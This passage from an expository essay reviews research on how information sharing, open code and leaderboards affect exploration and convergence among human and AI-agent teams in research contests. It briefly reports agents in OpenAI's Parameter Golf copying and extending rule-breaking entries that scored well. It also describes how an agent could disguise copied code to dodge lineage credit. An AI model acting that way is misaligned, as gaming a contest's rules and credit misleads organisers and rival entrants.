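where *a*ₙ depends only on *N* and grows slowly: it is 0 for one attempt, about 1.54 for ten and about 2.51 for a hundred. On a task about classifying points in a network, a single agent averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, and a team of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The formula predicts 82 for the best of 100 agents and 92 for the best of ten teams. A single team of 100 is one attempt, so it can expect only its average score. It would need a much higher average than the small teams, and the average actually fell between 64 and 100 agents on all four tasks.

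Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to copying. In one team, an agent found a new best solution, and within ten minutes six of its eight teammates had submitted it too. But they ran the large teams only one to five times at each size. In the largest teams, the forum's index listed only the newest and unread posts, so agents may also have missed useful findings.

These ten teams closely resemble ten research groups that share information internally but keep secrets from each other. Rivalry between such groups may therefore do less harm than it seems to, because it stops them all from adopting one group's favourite approach. However, Wang and colleagues didn't test whether the teams would have done even better by exchanging a few findings.

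### Everyone adopts the first good answer

Social scientists had modelled this danger long before there were AI agents to test. In a 2007 simulation called *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation*, David Lazer and Allan Friedman gave 100 simulated agents a problem with many yes-or-no choices, where the value of each choice depended on some of the others. Every agent started with a random solution and then followed the same rule in each round:

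1. Look at the solutions of the agents you are connected to. If any scores higher than yours, copy the best one.
2. If none does, change one of your own choices at random, and keep the change if your score rises.

Sharing solutions quickly can leave a group stuck on a worse one. Suppose a problem has four choices, each written as 0 or 1. The solution 1111 has the highest score, 10. The solution 0000 scores 7, and changing any one of its digits lowers the score. One agent holds 1110, which scores only 5 but is one change away from 1111. If this agent sees 0000 right away, it copies that solution, and soon the whole group is stuck at 7. If it sees 0000 a few rounds later, it may already have found 1111, and the others will copy that instead.

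In Lazer and Friedman's simulation, networks that spread solutions quickly did better at first, but slower networks found better solutions in the long run because their members had tried more possibilities before settling on one.

Agents can also give up on a good idea because of misleading evidence. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, the philosopher Kevin Zollman adapts a model from economics that works well as a story about doctors. Drug A cures half of all patients, and everyone knows it. Drug B cures either slightly more (0.5 + φ) or slightly fewer (0.5 − φ), and each doctor starts with some belief about which is true. Doctors who think B is better prescribe it and report their results to the colleagues they are connected to. The others prescribe A, which teaches them nothing about B. After each round, Bayes' rule multiplies a doctor's odds that B is better by

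((0.5 + φ)/(0.5 − φ))^(cures − failures),

counting all the results for B that the doctor has seen.

Suppose B really is better, with φ = 0.001, and a doctor is 53% confident in it. The doctor gives it to 1,000 patients and cures 480. With a drug this close to 50%, a result at least that bad happens about one time in ten. The doctor's confidence falls to 49%, so the doctor goes back to A. If every doctor hears about this result and a few others like it, all of them may abandon B, and nobody produces the evidence that would correct the mistake. When each doctor hears from only a few colleagues, someone is likely to miss the bad news and keep testing B. With ten doctors, the group settles on the better drug in about 89% of simulations if everyone hears everything. If each doctor hears from only two others, the group settles on the better drug in about 97% of simulations but takes longer to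 do so.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) varied the assumptions and found that the advantage of limited contact doesn't hold across much of their range. If B is clearly better than A, for example, bad luck rarely misleads anyone, so doctors lose little by hearing every result.

The best-known experiment with people also found the opposite. In *Collaborative learning in networks* (2012), Winter Mason and Duncan Watts ran 256 online games with groups of 16. Participants searched a map for hidden oil, and each could see where three others had drilled and what they had earned. Groups whose networks passed information along quickly earned more. They weren't significantly more likely to find the best spot, according to *Problem Complexity in Parallel Problem Solving* (2014), so they may have earned more because news of good spots spread sooner.

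*Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) shows that both results can follow from the same model, depending on how people choose which solution to copy. Slow networks do better when people copy the best solution they can see, while fast networks do better when people copy the most common one, because several people must then adopt a solution before it spreads. Another difference is that Mason and Watts's participants explored more when their network was fast, whereas Lazer and Friedman's agents explored only when they had nobody better to copy.

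A leaderboard makes the best solution the easiest one to copy, so it probably leads to the kind of copying that works better in slow networks. A data science competition in Brackbill and Centola's *Impact of network structure on collective learning* (2020) provides some support for this. In every trial, groups with slow networks found better solutions than groups with fast ones.

Waiting for others' results, like copying, might lead members of a well-connected group to explore less. Suppose an agent gives up 0.3 to test a new direction, which has an even chance of working and being worth 1 to everyone who knows about it. An agent on its own gains 0.2 on average by testing it. An agent that can see others' results can expect 0.5 if someone else runs the test, so it prefers to wait. *Experimentation in Networks* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2022) analyses agents that make this choice deliberately.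 The more connections they have, the less they discover in total, and they are best off with a moderate number.

### Agents that think alike

AI agents may converge even without copying, because agents running on the same model tend to have the same ideas. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, reported on teams of nine Claude agents working on an open problem in AI safety: how to train a strong model using only the judgments of a weaker one. The agents could post findings to a forum, read each other's and exchange code. Their score was the share of the performance gap that their method closed:

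(trained model − weak teacher) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak teacher).

Two researchers had spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days.

Wen and colleagues gave each agent in one team a different research direction to start from and let the agents in another team choose for themselves. The team with assigned directions improved faster and finished higher. To measure the diversity of ideas, the researchers had a model sort the agents' proposals into eleven families of methods, then calculated the entropy of the distribution. For nine agents, the entropy is 3.17 bits if each works on a different family, 1.58 if they split evenly among three families, and zero if they all choose the same one. The agents that chose for themselves quickly converged on a few families, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its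 own answers.

Both teams had the forum, so we can't tell from this comparison whether sharing caused the convergence. The agents might have copied each other or started with the same favourite idea. Anthropic's experiments suggest that the second explanation is at least partly right. When 30 agents came online at the same moment to build a game together, 18 gave their code branch the same name.

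The agents' success on their test also didn't carry over to a larger system. Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods, which had scored 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, and it improved results by only half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. They suspect they didn't get a clear enough signal from the larger model, but note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they worked with. A forum can spread a method that relies on such features through the whole team because it looks like the best one available.

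Even correct information can lead identical agents to choose the same resource. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 16 agents send jobs to two servers. Server A had recovered from a failure, but its status report still listed it as unavailable. In one test, nine agents still had a job to finish and one round left. A could handle six jobs and B two, so the group could complete eight. When Claude Haiku 5.5 agents saw a record showing that A had just completed a job, all nine chose A, so the group completed only six jobs and left B unused.

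This was a poor choice even for a selfish agent, because with eight others at A, an agent has a 6/9 chance of success there but is certain to succeed at B. The shared record still helped overall, cutting the share of missed deadlines from about 30% to 19%. All five models that Ezaki and colleagues tested left some capacity unused after seeing the record. With two of the models, agents spread out better when each received a different number, even without being told what it was for.

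Research directions rarely have limits as strict as a server's, but they can also get crowded. The tenth agent to refine the leading solution probably adds much less than the first agent to try something else. Assigning otherwise identical agents different directions, like assigning them different numbers, gives them a reason to make different choices.

How a team assigns work affects its results. Wang and colleagues also tried teams in which a manager agent handed out the work and collected the reports, while the other agents couldn't talk to each other. On three tasks, these teams did worse than both ordinary teams and agents working alone, because everyone had to wait for the manager. By contrast, Wen and colleagues gave their agents only a starting direction, then let them talk and change course.

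Sometimes a group converges because its members don't pass on what only they know. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, but the facts that only individual agents knew, put together, favoured the right one. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other models. A single agent that had all the facts almost always chose correctly. These agents had no reason to compete, so rewards for sharing might not be enough if agents don't recognise which of their findings matter.

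### Taking breaks from one another

If constant contact leads to copying and isolation keeps good ideas from spreading, alternating between them might work better than either. *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence* (Bernstein, Shore and Lazer, 2018) tested this with people in groups of three. In each of 17 rounds, participants tried to find the shortest route through the same 25 cities. Some saw the others' routes every round, some every third round, and some never.

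| Contact | Groups that found the shortest route | Different routes tried per group | Found the shortest route when participants could reload their own best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every round | 33.3% | 21.4 | 39.1% |
| Every third round | 48.3% | 27.5 | 39.3% |
| Never | 44.1% | 30.5 | 38.1% |

Groups with occasional contact found the shortest route more often than groups in constant contact, and about as often as isolated groups (48.3% versus 44.1%, a difference that could be chance). Their average route was better than that of isolated groups and as good as that of groups in constant contact. Even participants who already had the best route in their group improved most in the rounds when they saw the others' routes, because a worse route can still contain a good section they missed.

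The last column of the table comes from a second set of trials, in which participants could restore their own best route with one click. This made them explore less, and the advantage of occasional contact disappeared. EinsteinArena always keeps every agent's best solution available, so hiding rivals' solutions for a few days at a time might achieve little there if agents spend the break polishing their own. Agents running on the same model could also all try the same thing during the break.

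### Which problems reward sharing?

The effect of sharing depends heavily on the problem. If small improvements lead to the best solution from any starting point, agents lose nothing by all copying the leader. Copying becomes dangerous when a problem has many solutions that look good but can't be improved step by step. Mason suspects that slow networks do better in the long run only on such problems, which would explain why they had no advantage in the oil game. The kissing number problem has solutions like this, including the early arrangement that several agents kept refining.

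The effect of sharing also depends on how much time the group has. Lazer and Friedman's fast networks are ahead early on, whereas Park and colleagues' teams start out behind. The results differ because communication uses no resources in Lazer and Friedman's simulation, while real agents have to use tokens for it. When little time is left, it is therefore worth copying a finished solution, but probably not worth starting a long discussion.

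The problem Zollman describes comes from noisy evidence. An exact verifier largely removes that problem for finished solutions, because their scores don't depend on luck. But a verifier can't show that an approach is hopeless. An agent that reports that a family of constructions doesn't work may only have searched badly, and everyone who believes the report will stop looking there. Reports of failure are more useful when they include what the agent tried and for how long, so that others can judge whether to try again.

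Whether sharing helps also depends on what agents share. In *Facts and Figuring* (Shore, Bernstein and Lazer, 2015), groups of 16 people had to collect clues and work out what they meant. People in tightly connected networks gathered more varied information but came up with less varied theories. If the same is true of agents, a platform could let them share test results and numerical pitfalls freely but delay the release of complete solutions. EinsteinArena instead publishes the leading solution immediately and lets agents decide what else to share.

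## What happens when a contest makes entrants publish their methods?

EinsteinArena requires agents to publish their solutions but not the programs that found them. Some contests require the program too, so rivals can copy the whole method. This gives entrants more to build on, but it may also reduce each entrant's incentive to develop anything themselves.

In *“Open” disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) measured both effects in a two-week contest on TopCoder, a programming competition platform. The problem came from Harvard Medical School. Entrants had to write a program that identified the gene segments making up each of 100,000 genetic sequences, and an automated test scored it for accuracy and speed.

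### One contest under three rules

Boudreau and Lakhani ranked the 733 TopCoder members who signed up by skill, split the ranking into consecutive sets of three, and randomly assigned one member of each set to each of three groups. In the closed group, nobody could see anyone else's code until the contest ended. In the open group, everyone could see each program as soon as its author submitted it. The mixed group was closed for the first week and open for the second, when the first week's programs also became visible. Even the closed group could see everyone's scores and ranks, so the experiment tests the effect of open code, not a leaderboard.

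Each group had $1,000 in prize money a week. In the closed group, the top five shared all of it, and the winner received $500. In the open group, the top five shared half, and the winner received $250. The other half went to the people whose earlier programs the top five said they had used, a form of lineage credit.

| | Closed | Mixed | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members assigned | 245 | 244 | 244 |
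| Members who submitted a program | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Programs submitted | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Times a member opened someone else's program | 0 | 654 | 1,359 |
| Different approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Score that one entrant in ten beat | 47 | 61 | 94 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

Fewer people entered when their code would be public, but this is the least certain result. With groups of this size, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 13 entrants about one time in nine. Boudreau and Lakhani report that the difference is clearer once they account for skill.

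Entrants in the open group also submitted fewer programs, averaging three each compared with seven in the closed group, and reported working 10 hours instead of 14. The number of submissions probably exaggerates the drop in effort, because some entrants may have delayed submitting to keep their code from rivals, while others could learn from a rival's score without running their own test. The halved first prize may also have discouraged people. The experiment changed the prizes and the disclosure rule together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

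Entrants reused each other's work extensively. Of the 33 people who submitted programs in the open group, 30 looked at other people's code, and they opened about 34 programs each. They did most of this reading in the first week.

To measure the variety of approaches, three experts identified ten basic techniques in the programs and counted each combination as a separate approach. The open group tried fewer approaches in total but more per submission, about one for every five programs compared with one for every twelve in the closed group. Part of the drop in variety may therefore come from people submitting less. But the open group's programs were also more concentrated, as if split evenly among about seven approaches, compared with ten for the closed group. All of the open group's programs used approaches from the better half of those tried in the whole experiment, whereas the closed group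 put a lot of work into approaches that never scored well.

The open group's best programs were far better than the closed group's, but its median score was slightly lower. Anyone in the open group could have resubmitted the leader's program under their own name, so the people with low scores had presumably tried once or twice and left.

Only one group worked under each rule, and this limitation matters most for the scores. When 33 people copy from each other, their results aren't 33 independent observations. If the person with the best early idea had been in the closed group, the comparison might have looked different. The mixed group's results are somewhat reassuring because they fall between those of the other two groups on most measures. Boudreau and Lakhani don't expect open code to produce better solutions in every contest, but they think the trade-off will carry over.

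The mixed group had nearly as many entrants and approaches as the closed group and the highest median score, though its best program scored well below the open group's best. One trial can't establish that a delay is a good compromise, but it suggests that operators have options between publishing everything immediately and publishing nothing until the end.

### Why more reuse can mean less independent search

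Suppose a new approach takes ten hours to develop and has a one-in-ten chance of beating everything else, while improving an existing program takes one hour. If code is secret, an entrant whose new approach succeeds wins the contest, so ten hours of work give a 10% chance of the prize.

If code is open, rivals can start improving a new program as soon as it appears. Suppose the inventor spent ten hours on the program, and five entrants, including the inventor, are equally likely to make the last improvement before the contest closes. Each then has a 20% chance of winning, although the other four did none of the original work.

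Lineage credit restores some of the reward for inventing a method by giving the inventor a share of the prize. If that share is half, ten hours of work give the inventor a 10% chance of half the prize, which is half the expected reward of keeping the method secret.

Open code would lead entrants to converge on similar solutions even if nobody cared about prizes. As in Lazer and Friedman's simulation, they can all see the same leading solution and have the same reason to copy it. Boudreau and Lakhani therefore suggest disclosure during the contest when the best approach is already well known, and disclosure at the end when wide experimentation is valuable.

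An inventor can also withhold a program until the last minutes of the contest. This had a serious drawback on TopCoder, where entrants couldn't score programs on their own machines and had to publish them to find out how good they were. EinsteinArena's verifier is public, so agents there can score their work without publishing it, which makes a disclosure rule much easier to evade.

### Fourteen years of open code

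MathWorks, the company behind the programming language MATLAB, ran contests with open code from 1998 to 2012. Each lasted about a week and set an optimisation problem too hard to solve exactly in the time available, such as finding a short route through many cities. Entrants never saw the test cases. Gulley (2016), in *In Praise of Tweaking*, gives the scoring rule for the early contests, which combined the quality of the result with the running time *t*:

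score = *k*₁ × distance + *k*₂ × e^(*k*₃*t*),

where a low score wins and the organisers chose the three constants for each problem.

The website showed every program with its score and a button for editing it. Someone who noticed an unused variable in the leading program could delete it, resubmit the program and take first place. Entrants complained about this "tweaking" more than anything else, and argued over who deserved credit for the code. Gulley, who helped run the contests, thinks tweaking also kept them coming back.

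*Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2018) analysed 47,967 entries from 19 of these contests. Half the entries were more than 90% similar to the program then in the lead. Only about 6% of entries took the lead, and among those, tweaks outnumbered leaps (programs unlike the previous leader) by 16 to 1. The average successful leap improved the score by about eleven times as much as the average successful tweak, so successful tweaks together added roughly one and a half times as much as successful leaps. But the tweaks partly depended on the leaps, since each leap gave the tweakers new code to improve.

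Entries became more alike as each contest went on. From 2004, the organisers delayed disclosure. On the first day, called "darkness", entrants saw no scores. On the second, "twilight", they learned only how their own entries ranked. On the third, everything became public. Programs written while the code was hidden had little in common, which supports the TopCoder finding that open code makes entrants converge. The contests had no closed version for comparison, so they can't show whether open code led to better final programs.

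On average, a program that took the lead contained lines first written by 19 different entrants, even though most entrants had copied from only a few recent programs. A later analysis, *Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2020), found that the entrants who contributed most to progress were willing both to copy and to try new ideas. A rule that discouraged all copying might therefore have held back some of the best innovators.

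### Why enter if everyone can copy you?

The MATLAB contests drew about 120 people each, some of whom submitted hundreds of programs for little more than a branded T-shirt. Gulley believes that valuable prizes would have made the arguments over credit much worse: "An enterprise held together by reputation is easily damaged by cash." Open code helps entrants who want recognition from other experts, because those experts can see how clever their work is. If the final winner gets a cash prize, open code mainly helps an entrant's rivals.

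Steam engineers in Cornwall had faced a similar choice two centuries earlier. The county's copper and tin mines needed engines to pump out water, and coal was expensive because it had to come by sea. In 1811, eleven years after James Watt's steam-engine patent expired, a mine manager named Joel Lean began publishing a monthly report later known as Lean's Engine Reporter. It was in effect a leaderboard with open methods, listing each engine's "duty" (the weight of water it could raise by one foot for each bushel of coal), details of its design, and the name of its engineer.

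Engineers took part because ranking high on the list brought them work. They made their living building and maintaining engines for different mines, so an engineer whose design others copied could still profit from being known as its designer. Many investors held shares in several mines and gained when an improvement spread from one to another. The mines had little to lose, because one mine's lower coal bill hardly affected the price another got for its copper.

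The average duty of the reported engines roughly tripled over the next thirty years. We can't attribute all of this increase to the reports, because high-pressure steam was spreading at the same time and owners of poor engines had less reason to have them listed. Still, the engineers published their methods for decades while competing for rank, which might seem unlikely from the TopCoder result alone. They had a reward that copying didn't take away, and an AI agent's owner could too if a good record on a public platform brought customers.

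### What other contests require

Contests differ in what they make entrants disclose, when they must do it and who gets to see it.

| Contest | What entrants must disclose | When |
|---|---|---|
| MATLAB contests | All submitted code, to everyone | At once; after two days from 2004 |
| Netflix Prize | The winner's method, to everyone; code to the judges | Once a year, if the winner takes the prize |
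| Kaggle | Usually nothing to rivals; winners give their code to the host | After the contest |
| NanoGPT speedrun | The code for each new record, to everyone | When the record enters the public history |
| Concordia | Code to the organisers; wider release may be a condition for a prize | In the final evaluation |

The Netflix Prize, which began in 2006, offered $1 million for predicting film ratings 10% more accurately than Netflix's own system. Until someone reached that target, the best team each year could win a $50,000 progress prize if it improved on the previous best by at least 1%. In its announcement, Netflix (2006) required winners to license their method to the company and "describe to the world how you did it and why it works". Wikipedia's *Netflix Prize* adds that the company would publish the description but not the code, and that a team could turn down the prize to keep both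 secret.

The Netflix Prize in effect paid teams $50,000 to disclose their methods. If we ignore prestige, a team should have accepted the money as long as publishing lowered its chance of winning the $1 million grand prize by less than five percentage points. A team from AT&T Labs won the first progress prize in 2007 with an improvement of 8.43%, and Slashdot noted that the rules required it to publish its solution. Every rival could then start from a method that had already achieved most of the improvement needed to win the grand prize.

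The teams also shared more privately by merging. Both the group that won the grand prize in 2009 and the team it narrowly beat were mergers of former competitors. Rivals that merge are rewarded as a group instead of by their rank against each other, and they can exchange everything without helping anyone else.

The standard rules on Kaggle, a large platform for data science contests, forbid teams from privately exchanging code with each other but let anyone post code where all entrants can see it. An entrant therefore can't trade tricks privately with a rival team, though teams can usually merge until a set date. Kaggle has also awarded medals for public notebooks that other users find helpful, which rewards sharing separately from the contest score.

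Entrants may hide even small details when the rules let them. The 2024 Concordia contest, whose sponsors included Google DeepMind, asked teams to build agents that could cooperate with strangers in simulated situations such as haggling over fruit or organising a strike. All the agents ran on the same language model, so teams competed on the design around it. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* that 25 teams submitted final agents. Teams could appear on the leaderboard without releasing their code, but the organisers reserved the right to withhold prizes from those that did.

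In a survey afterwards, twenty of the teams said they had regularly watched the leaders and adjusted their own strategies. Many had also tried to guess rivals' tactics from the names of their agents, which was sometimes easy. One finalist's name contained the words "loss aversion", the principle its designer had used. Although the contest was about cooperation, a few teams deliberately obscured their agents' names to make the agents harder to copy. Smith and colleagues don't say how many teams did this or whether it worked.

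### AI agents in a public record

In the NanoGPT speedrun, entrants compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight specialised chips. Each record comes with its code and a description, which the next entrant can build on. METR examined the 77 records that 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026. Together, these records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

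Entrants still invented new methods even though they had to publish their code. Only one of the first 20 records relied on an idea that originated in the speedrun, but a third of the later records did. The early idea was Muon, a training method that developers of much larger models later adopted. Early entrants had mostly borrowed techniques from published research, and once they had used the obvious ones, new ideas became a larger share of what was left. Nobody ran a closed contest alongside the speedrun, so it is unknown whether one would have produced more inventions or fewer.

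Four of the records, all from late 2025 or early 2026, are credited jointly to an AI agent and a human. One of these agents was the Station, the multi-agent system that also worked on kissing numbers. It found that the program had been silently ignoring one of its settings, a bug that human contributors had missed for months even though the code was public. Open code let the agent improve a program that dozens of others had built.

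METR judged the agents' ideas fairly shallow, but not noticeably different from recent human contributions. Four records are too few for a firm comparison, and agents have improved a lot since then. The public history also leaves out how much computing power the agents used, how closely people directed them and how many attempts failed. So even when a contest publishes all its winning code, rivals learn little about which approaches to avoid or how much they would need to spend to compete.

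### When copying takes minutes

MathWorks has since revived its contest with AI agents as entrants. In its post *Agent vs. Agent*, a MATLAB enthusiast describes giving each agent a personality, such as an Innovator that always tries to build something new and a Tweaker that tunes other agents' programs. The code arrived so quickly that the organiser had trouble following it and added another agent, the Commentator, to report each change of lead. The post gives no figures on copying or on the quality of the results. One person set up all the agents, so the contest doesn't show how agents with rival owners would respond to the rule.

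The incentives depend on how fast copying is compared with invention. If agents did both ten times faster than people, the trade-off in the earlier example would stay the same. But if improving a rival's program took six minutes while a new approach still took ten hours, an agent could try a hundred improvements, instead of ten, in the time it needed for one new approach. An owner who cared only about rank would then have even less reason to pay for the new approach.

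Agents can also read more than people can. The open TopCoder group produced 99 programs and its members opened about a third that many, whereas an agent could read all 99 in minutes. That would help it combine ideas from different programs, but it could also lead every agent to the same approach sooner.

Fast copying can also encourage new approaches, because small improvements run out sooner. In the MATLAB contests, people could spend days making a leading program slightly faster. If agents exhaust those improvements in an hour, then for the rest of the week only a new approach can take the lead. EinsteinArena's minimum margin for taking first place has a similar effect, since it rules out the smallest improvements from the start.

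It would also be harder to trace who copied whom. Miu and colleagues could recognise borrowed code because entrants left most of its lines unchanged, down to the arbitrary names of variables. An agent can rename every variable and reorganise a program in minutes without changing how it works. If lineage credit depended on matching lines, an agent could easily avoid sharing its prize. The TopCoder contest instead asked winners to name their sources. They had little reason to lie, because their answers didn't affect their own prize for placing in the top five. But an owner with several accounts could name another of its agents as the source.

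A delay before publication would give inventors some protection, but operators would have to set its length to suit the speed at which agents work. A two-day closed period made sense in a week-long contest between people. On EinsteinArena, agents went from the first nearly valid arrangement of 594 spheres to a valid arrangement of 604 in three days. If the platform had kept new solutions private for a week, KawaiiCorgi would not have seen the arrangement it started from in that time.

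## Do leaderboards push agents toward quick score gains?

When rivals' solutions are public, the quickest way up a leaderboard is often to take the leading solution and improve it slightly. Bianchi and colleagues worry that their leaderboard may favour such quick gains over slower work. This worry involves three claims: agents mostly take small steps, the ranking causes them to do so, and the final results suffer. Each claim needs separate evidence, because agents may take small steps for reasons unrelated to their rivals, and small steps are sometimes the best way to solve a problem.

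### Ten periods against a rival

Suppose two agents compete for ten periods. One makes small tweaks that add 1 point per period, so it finishes with 10 points. The other spends the first six periods on a slow direction, which yields nothing during that time and then adds 15 points with probability 0.6. Whether or not it works, the agent spends the last four periods making the same small tweaks as its rival.

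The slow direction leaves the agent with 19 points if it works and 4 if it fails, an average of 13. If the direction works, the agent finishes first but leads only in the last four periods, so its expected time in the lead is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 periods. If it tweaks instead, it ties with its rival throughout, which counts as half a win and five periods in the lead.

| | Tweaking throughout | Slow direction |
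|---|---|---|
| Expected final score | 10 | 13 |
| Chance of finishing first | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Expected periods in the lead | 5 | 2.4 |

Ranking agents at the end therefore doesn't discourage the slow direction here, but rewarding them for time in the lead does. Even if the slow direction were certain to work, it would give only four periods in the lead. With a 0.6 chance of success, it would give more time in the lead than tweaking only if the contest lasted more than 36 periods. A contest without a fixed end may in effect reward time in the lead if owners check the leaderboard occasionally and judge their agents by their current rank.

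Rewarding rank can make agents too bold as well as too cautious, depending on the number of rivals. If nine rivals all tweak, a tenth agent that also tweaks has a one-in-ten chance of finishing first and can expect to lead for one period, so the slow direction is better by both measures. If the slow direction worked only 20% of the time, a reward for final rank would still favour it because it would double the agent's chance of finishing first, even though it would lower the agent's expected score from 10 to 7.

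The result changes again if each of the original two agents can copy the other's best solution instantly and without effort. Assuming both find the same tweaks, they always tie, so final rank gives neither a reason to put effort into the slow direction. The group still benefits on average if one agent tries it, because the best final score then averages 15.4 (0.6 × 19 + 0.4 × 10), compared with 10 if neither does. A reward based on absolute score would make the attempt worthwhile for an agent if the effort were equivalent to losing less than 5.4 points, although each agent would rather the other one tried it.

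EinsteinArena falls between these cases. Agents can copy freely, but they must beat the top score by a minimum margin to take first place, which protects an inventor's lead as long as improvements are hard to find.

### Small changes to top entries

The best public record of what entrants do when they have coding agents comes from Parameter Golf, a contest OpenAI ran from 18 March to 30 April 2026. Entrants trained a small language model for at most ten minutes on eight specialised chips, and the model and its training code had to fit into 16 megabytes. The score was the average number of bits the model needed to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower was better.

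OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports over 2,000 submissions from more than 1,000 participants, the vast majority of whom mentioned using agents. Many submissions made small changes to top entries instead of trying a fundamentally new approach. OpenAI thinks this was often useful, because strong ideas spread quickly and other entrants refined them. But some entries that broke the rules also scored unusually well, and agents sometimes copied them and kept working on the same invalid approach. Hundreds of submissions arrived on some days, and OpenAI had to build an agent to flag entries for human review.

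The contest did rule out the smallest improvements. According to its page on *record submissions*, a new record had to beat the leader by at least 0.005 nats, a unit of prediction error, with statistical evidence that the gain wasn't luck. An entrant could still reach that margin by combining several smaller improvements. One entry OpenAI singled out for praise did roughly this, merging gains from two or three earlier submissions before making the model deeper.

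In *Parameter Golf*, an independent analysis, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) found that the best verified score fell from 1.2244 to 1.058, a 13.6% improvement, although single techniques rarely improved it by more than 1%. About 0.10 of the drop came in the first five days, 0.06 in the next month and less than 0.01 in the last eight days. They divide the contest into three phases, each beginning when one or two new techniques appeared and other entrants quickly adopted them. This resembles the MATLAB contests, where occasional leaps gave the tweakers new code to work on.

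Some of the largest gains took little work. Entrants lowered the score by 0.032 by giving the model more of the preceding text before each prediction, without changing the model itself. The starting program was deliberately basic, so many easy improvements were available. An entrant who cared only about the final result would also have started with those.

The top entries still differed from one another. Among the 429 that scored below 1.10, Paudel and Sheshappanavar found the twelve most common techniques in 222 different combinations, none of which accounted for more than 6% of the entries. The technique most strongly associated with better scores in this group, a decades-old method that predicts text from counts of short sequences, appeared in only 5% of the entries. That could mean entrants overlooked their best idea, but it could also reflect timing, since the technique became prominent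 only near the end. Most of the scores are also self-reported. Because entrants changed several things at once, the comparison can't isolate what any one technique contributed.

OpenAI gave experimental work a separate track, where it cared more about technical interest than score. Half the entries on that track's leaderboard beat the starting program, and the best reached 1.12, about what the main leaderboard had reached after five days. Unusual approaches were still well behind the main track when the contest ended, but six weeks may have been too short for some of them, and entrants presumably put most of their effort into the main track.

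OpenAI also thinks agents encouraged speculative work by making it much easier to try. In the ten-period example, if an agent could finish the slow direction in two periods instead of six, its expected time in the lead would rise from 2.4 to 4.8 periods, which is almost as long as it would get from tweaking. Whether agents favour quick gains may therefore depend on which kind of work they speed up more.

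Parameter Golf is good evidence that entrants who use agents take many small steps. We can't tell whether the ranking was the reason, because OpenAI didn't run the same contest without a ranking.

### The same habit without rivals

Agents also take small steps when they have no competitors. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) had a single agent design an image-recognition network over about ten weeks and a hundred experiments. After each experiment, the agent kept its change if the result beat the current best and undid it otherwise.

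In the later phases, the agent proposed only extensions of the current best design and never returned to one it had discarded, even during long periods without progress. Near the end, it found a modest improvement and then tried five narrow variations on it, all of which failed. Its notes from this period include plans to "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but it then proposed another change of the same kind.

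Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of this to the rule for keeping changes. An agent that must build on its best design and discard everything that scores worse will improve in small steps, whatever it would otherwise choose. When they let the agent edit code and read the literature, the share of its experiments that changed the code rose from a few percent to about three-quarters, with the same underlying model.

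However, some of the caution came from the agent itself. After a bold idea failed, it made safe proposals for several turns, even though the rules allowed another bold one. It didn't return to bold ideas until the researchers prompted it. This was one run on one problem, so how much of the caution came from the rule and how much from the agent is an informed guess.

A better-controlled study also found agents getting stuck when they had no competitors. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent eight times on the same programming problem and got final scores ranging from 68.3 to 100. Each run tended to settle on one family of approaches, which they call an "idea basin", and refine it, even when another run had found a much better one.

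The agent's own conversation history seems to be part of the cause. On 11 tasks, each scored from 0 to 1, periodically clearing that history while keeping the agent's files raised its average score from 0.45 to 0.55. An agent that rereads its earlier reasoning is apparently more likely to continue in the same direction, and removing a leaderboard wouldn't change that.

Teammates with a common goal can abandon slow directions too. In *Athanor*, where four agents improved a language model together, each agent's first training mixture drew 76–87% of its public data from the same source. At hour 36, one agent noticed that all the team's models depended on this source and trained a new line of models on other data. The new line scored worse on logic, so the agent dropped it. It then dropped a second alternative for the same reason, and by the fourth day all four agents were refining one model.

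These agents had no reason to beat each other, but they compared a new line of work with one that already had many hours of refinement. Almost any slow direction will lose that comparison at first. To find out whether the new work would catch up, the team would have had to accept lower scores for a while.

When a leaderboard makes agents converge, rivalry may not be the cause, because agents that are only trying to score well also have a reason to build on the leader. *Agora* (2026) describes a system in which agents share their experiments. To counter convergence, the system ranks earlier results by both their score and how few others have described a similar idea.

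*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) tracks this kind of convergence over 10,000 experiments by AI agents. Entropy, the measure of idea diversity that Wen and colleagues also used, fell from about 2.8 to 0.8 as the agents settled on one pretrained vision model. It then rose to about 3.8, which the paper attributes to prompt instructions that made the agents spend part of their effort on other ideas. The paper attributes the convergence to feedback from the shared leaderboard, but there was no comparison group without a leaderboard, and for 78% of the experiments the logs don't reliably record which agent ran them.

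None of these studies varies the reward for rank while keeping the feedback the same, so they can't rule out that rivalry makes agents more short-sighted. They do show that agents take small steps and abandon unpromising starts even without rivalry. If an operator removed the ranking but left the scores visible, much of this behaviour would probably remain.

### Do small steps lead to worse results?

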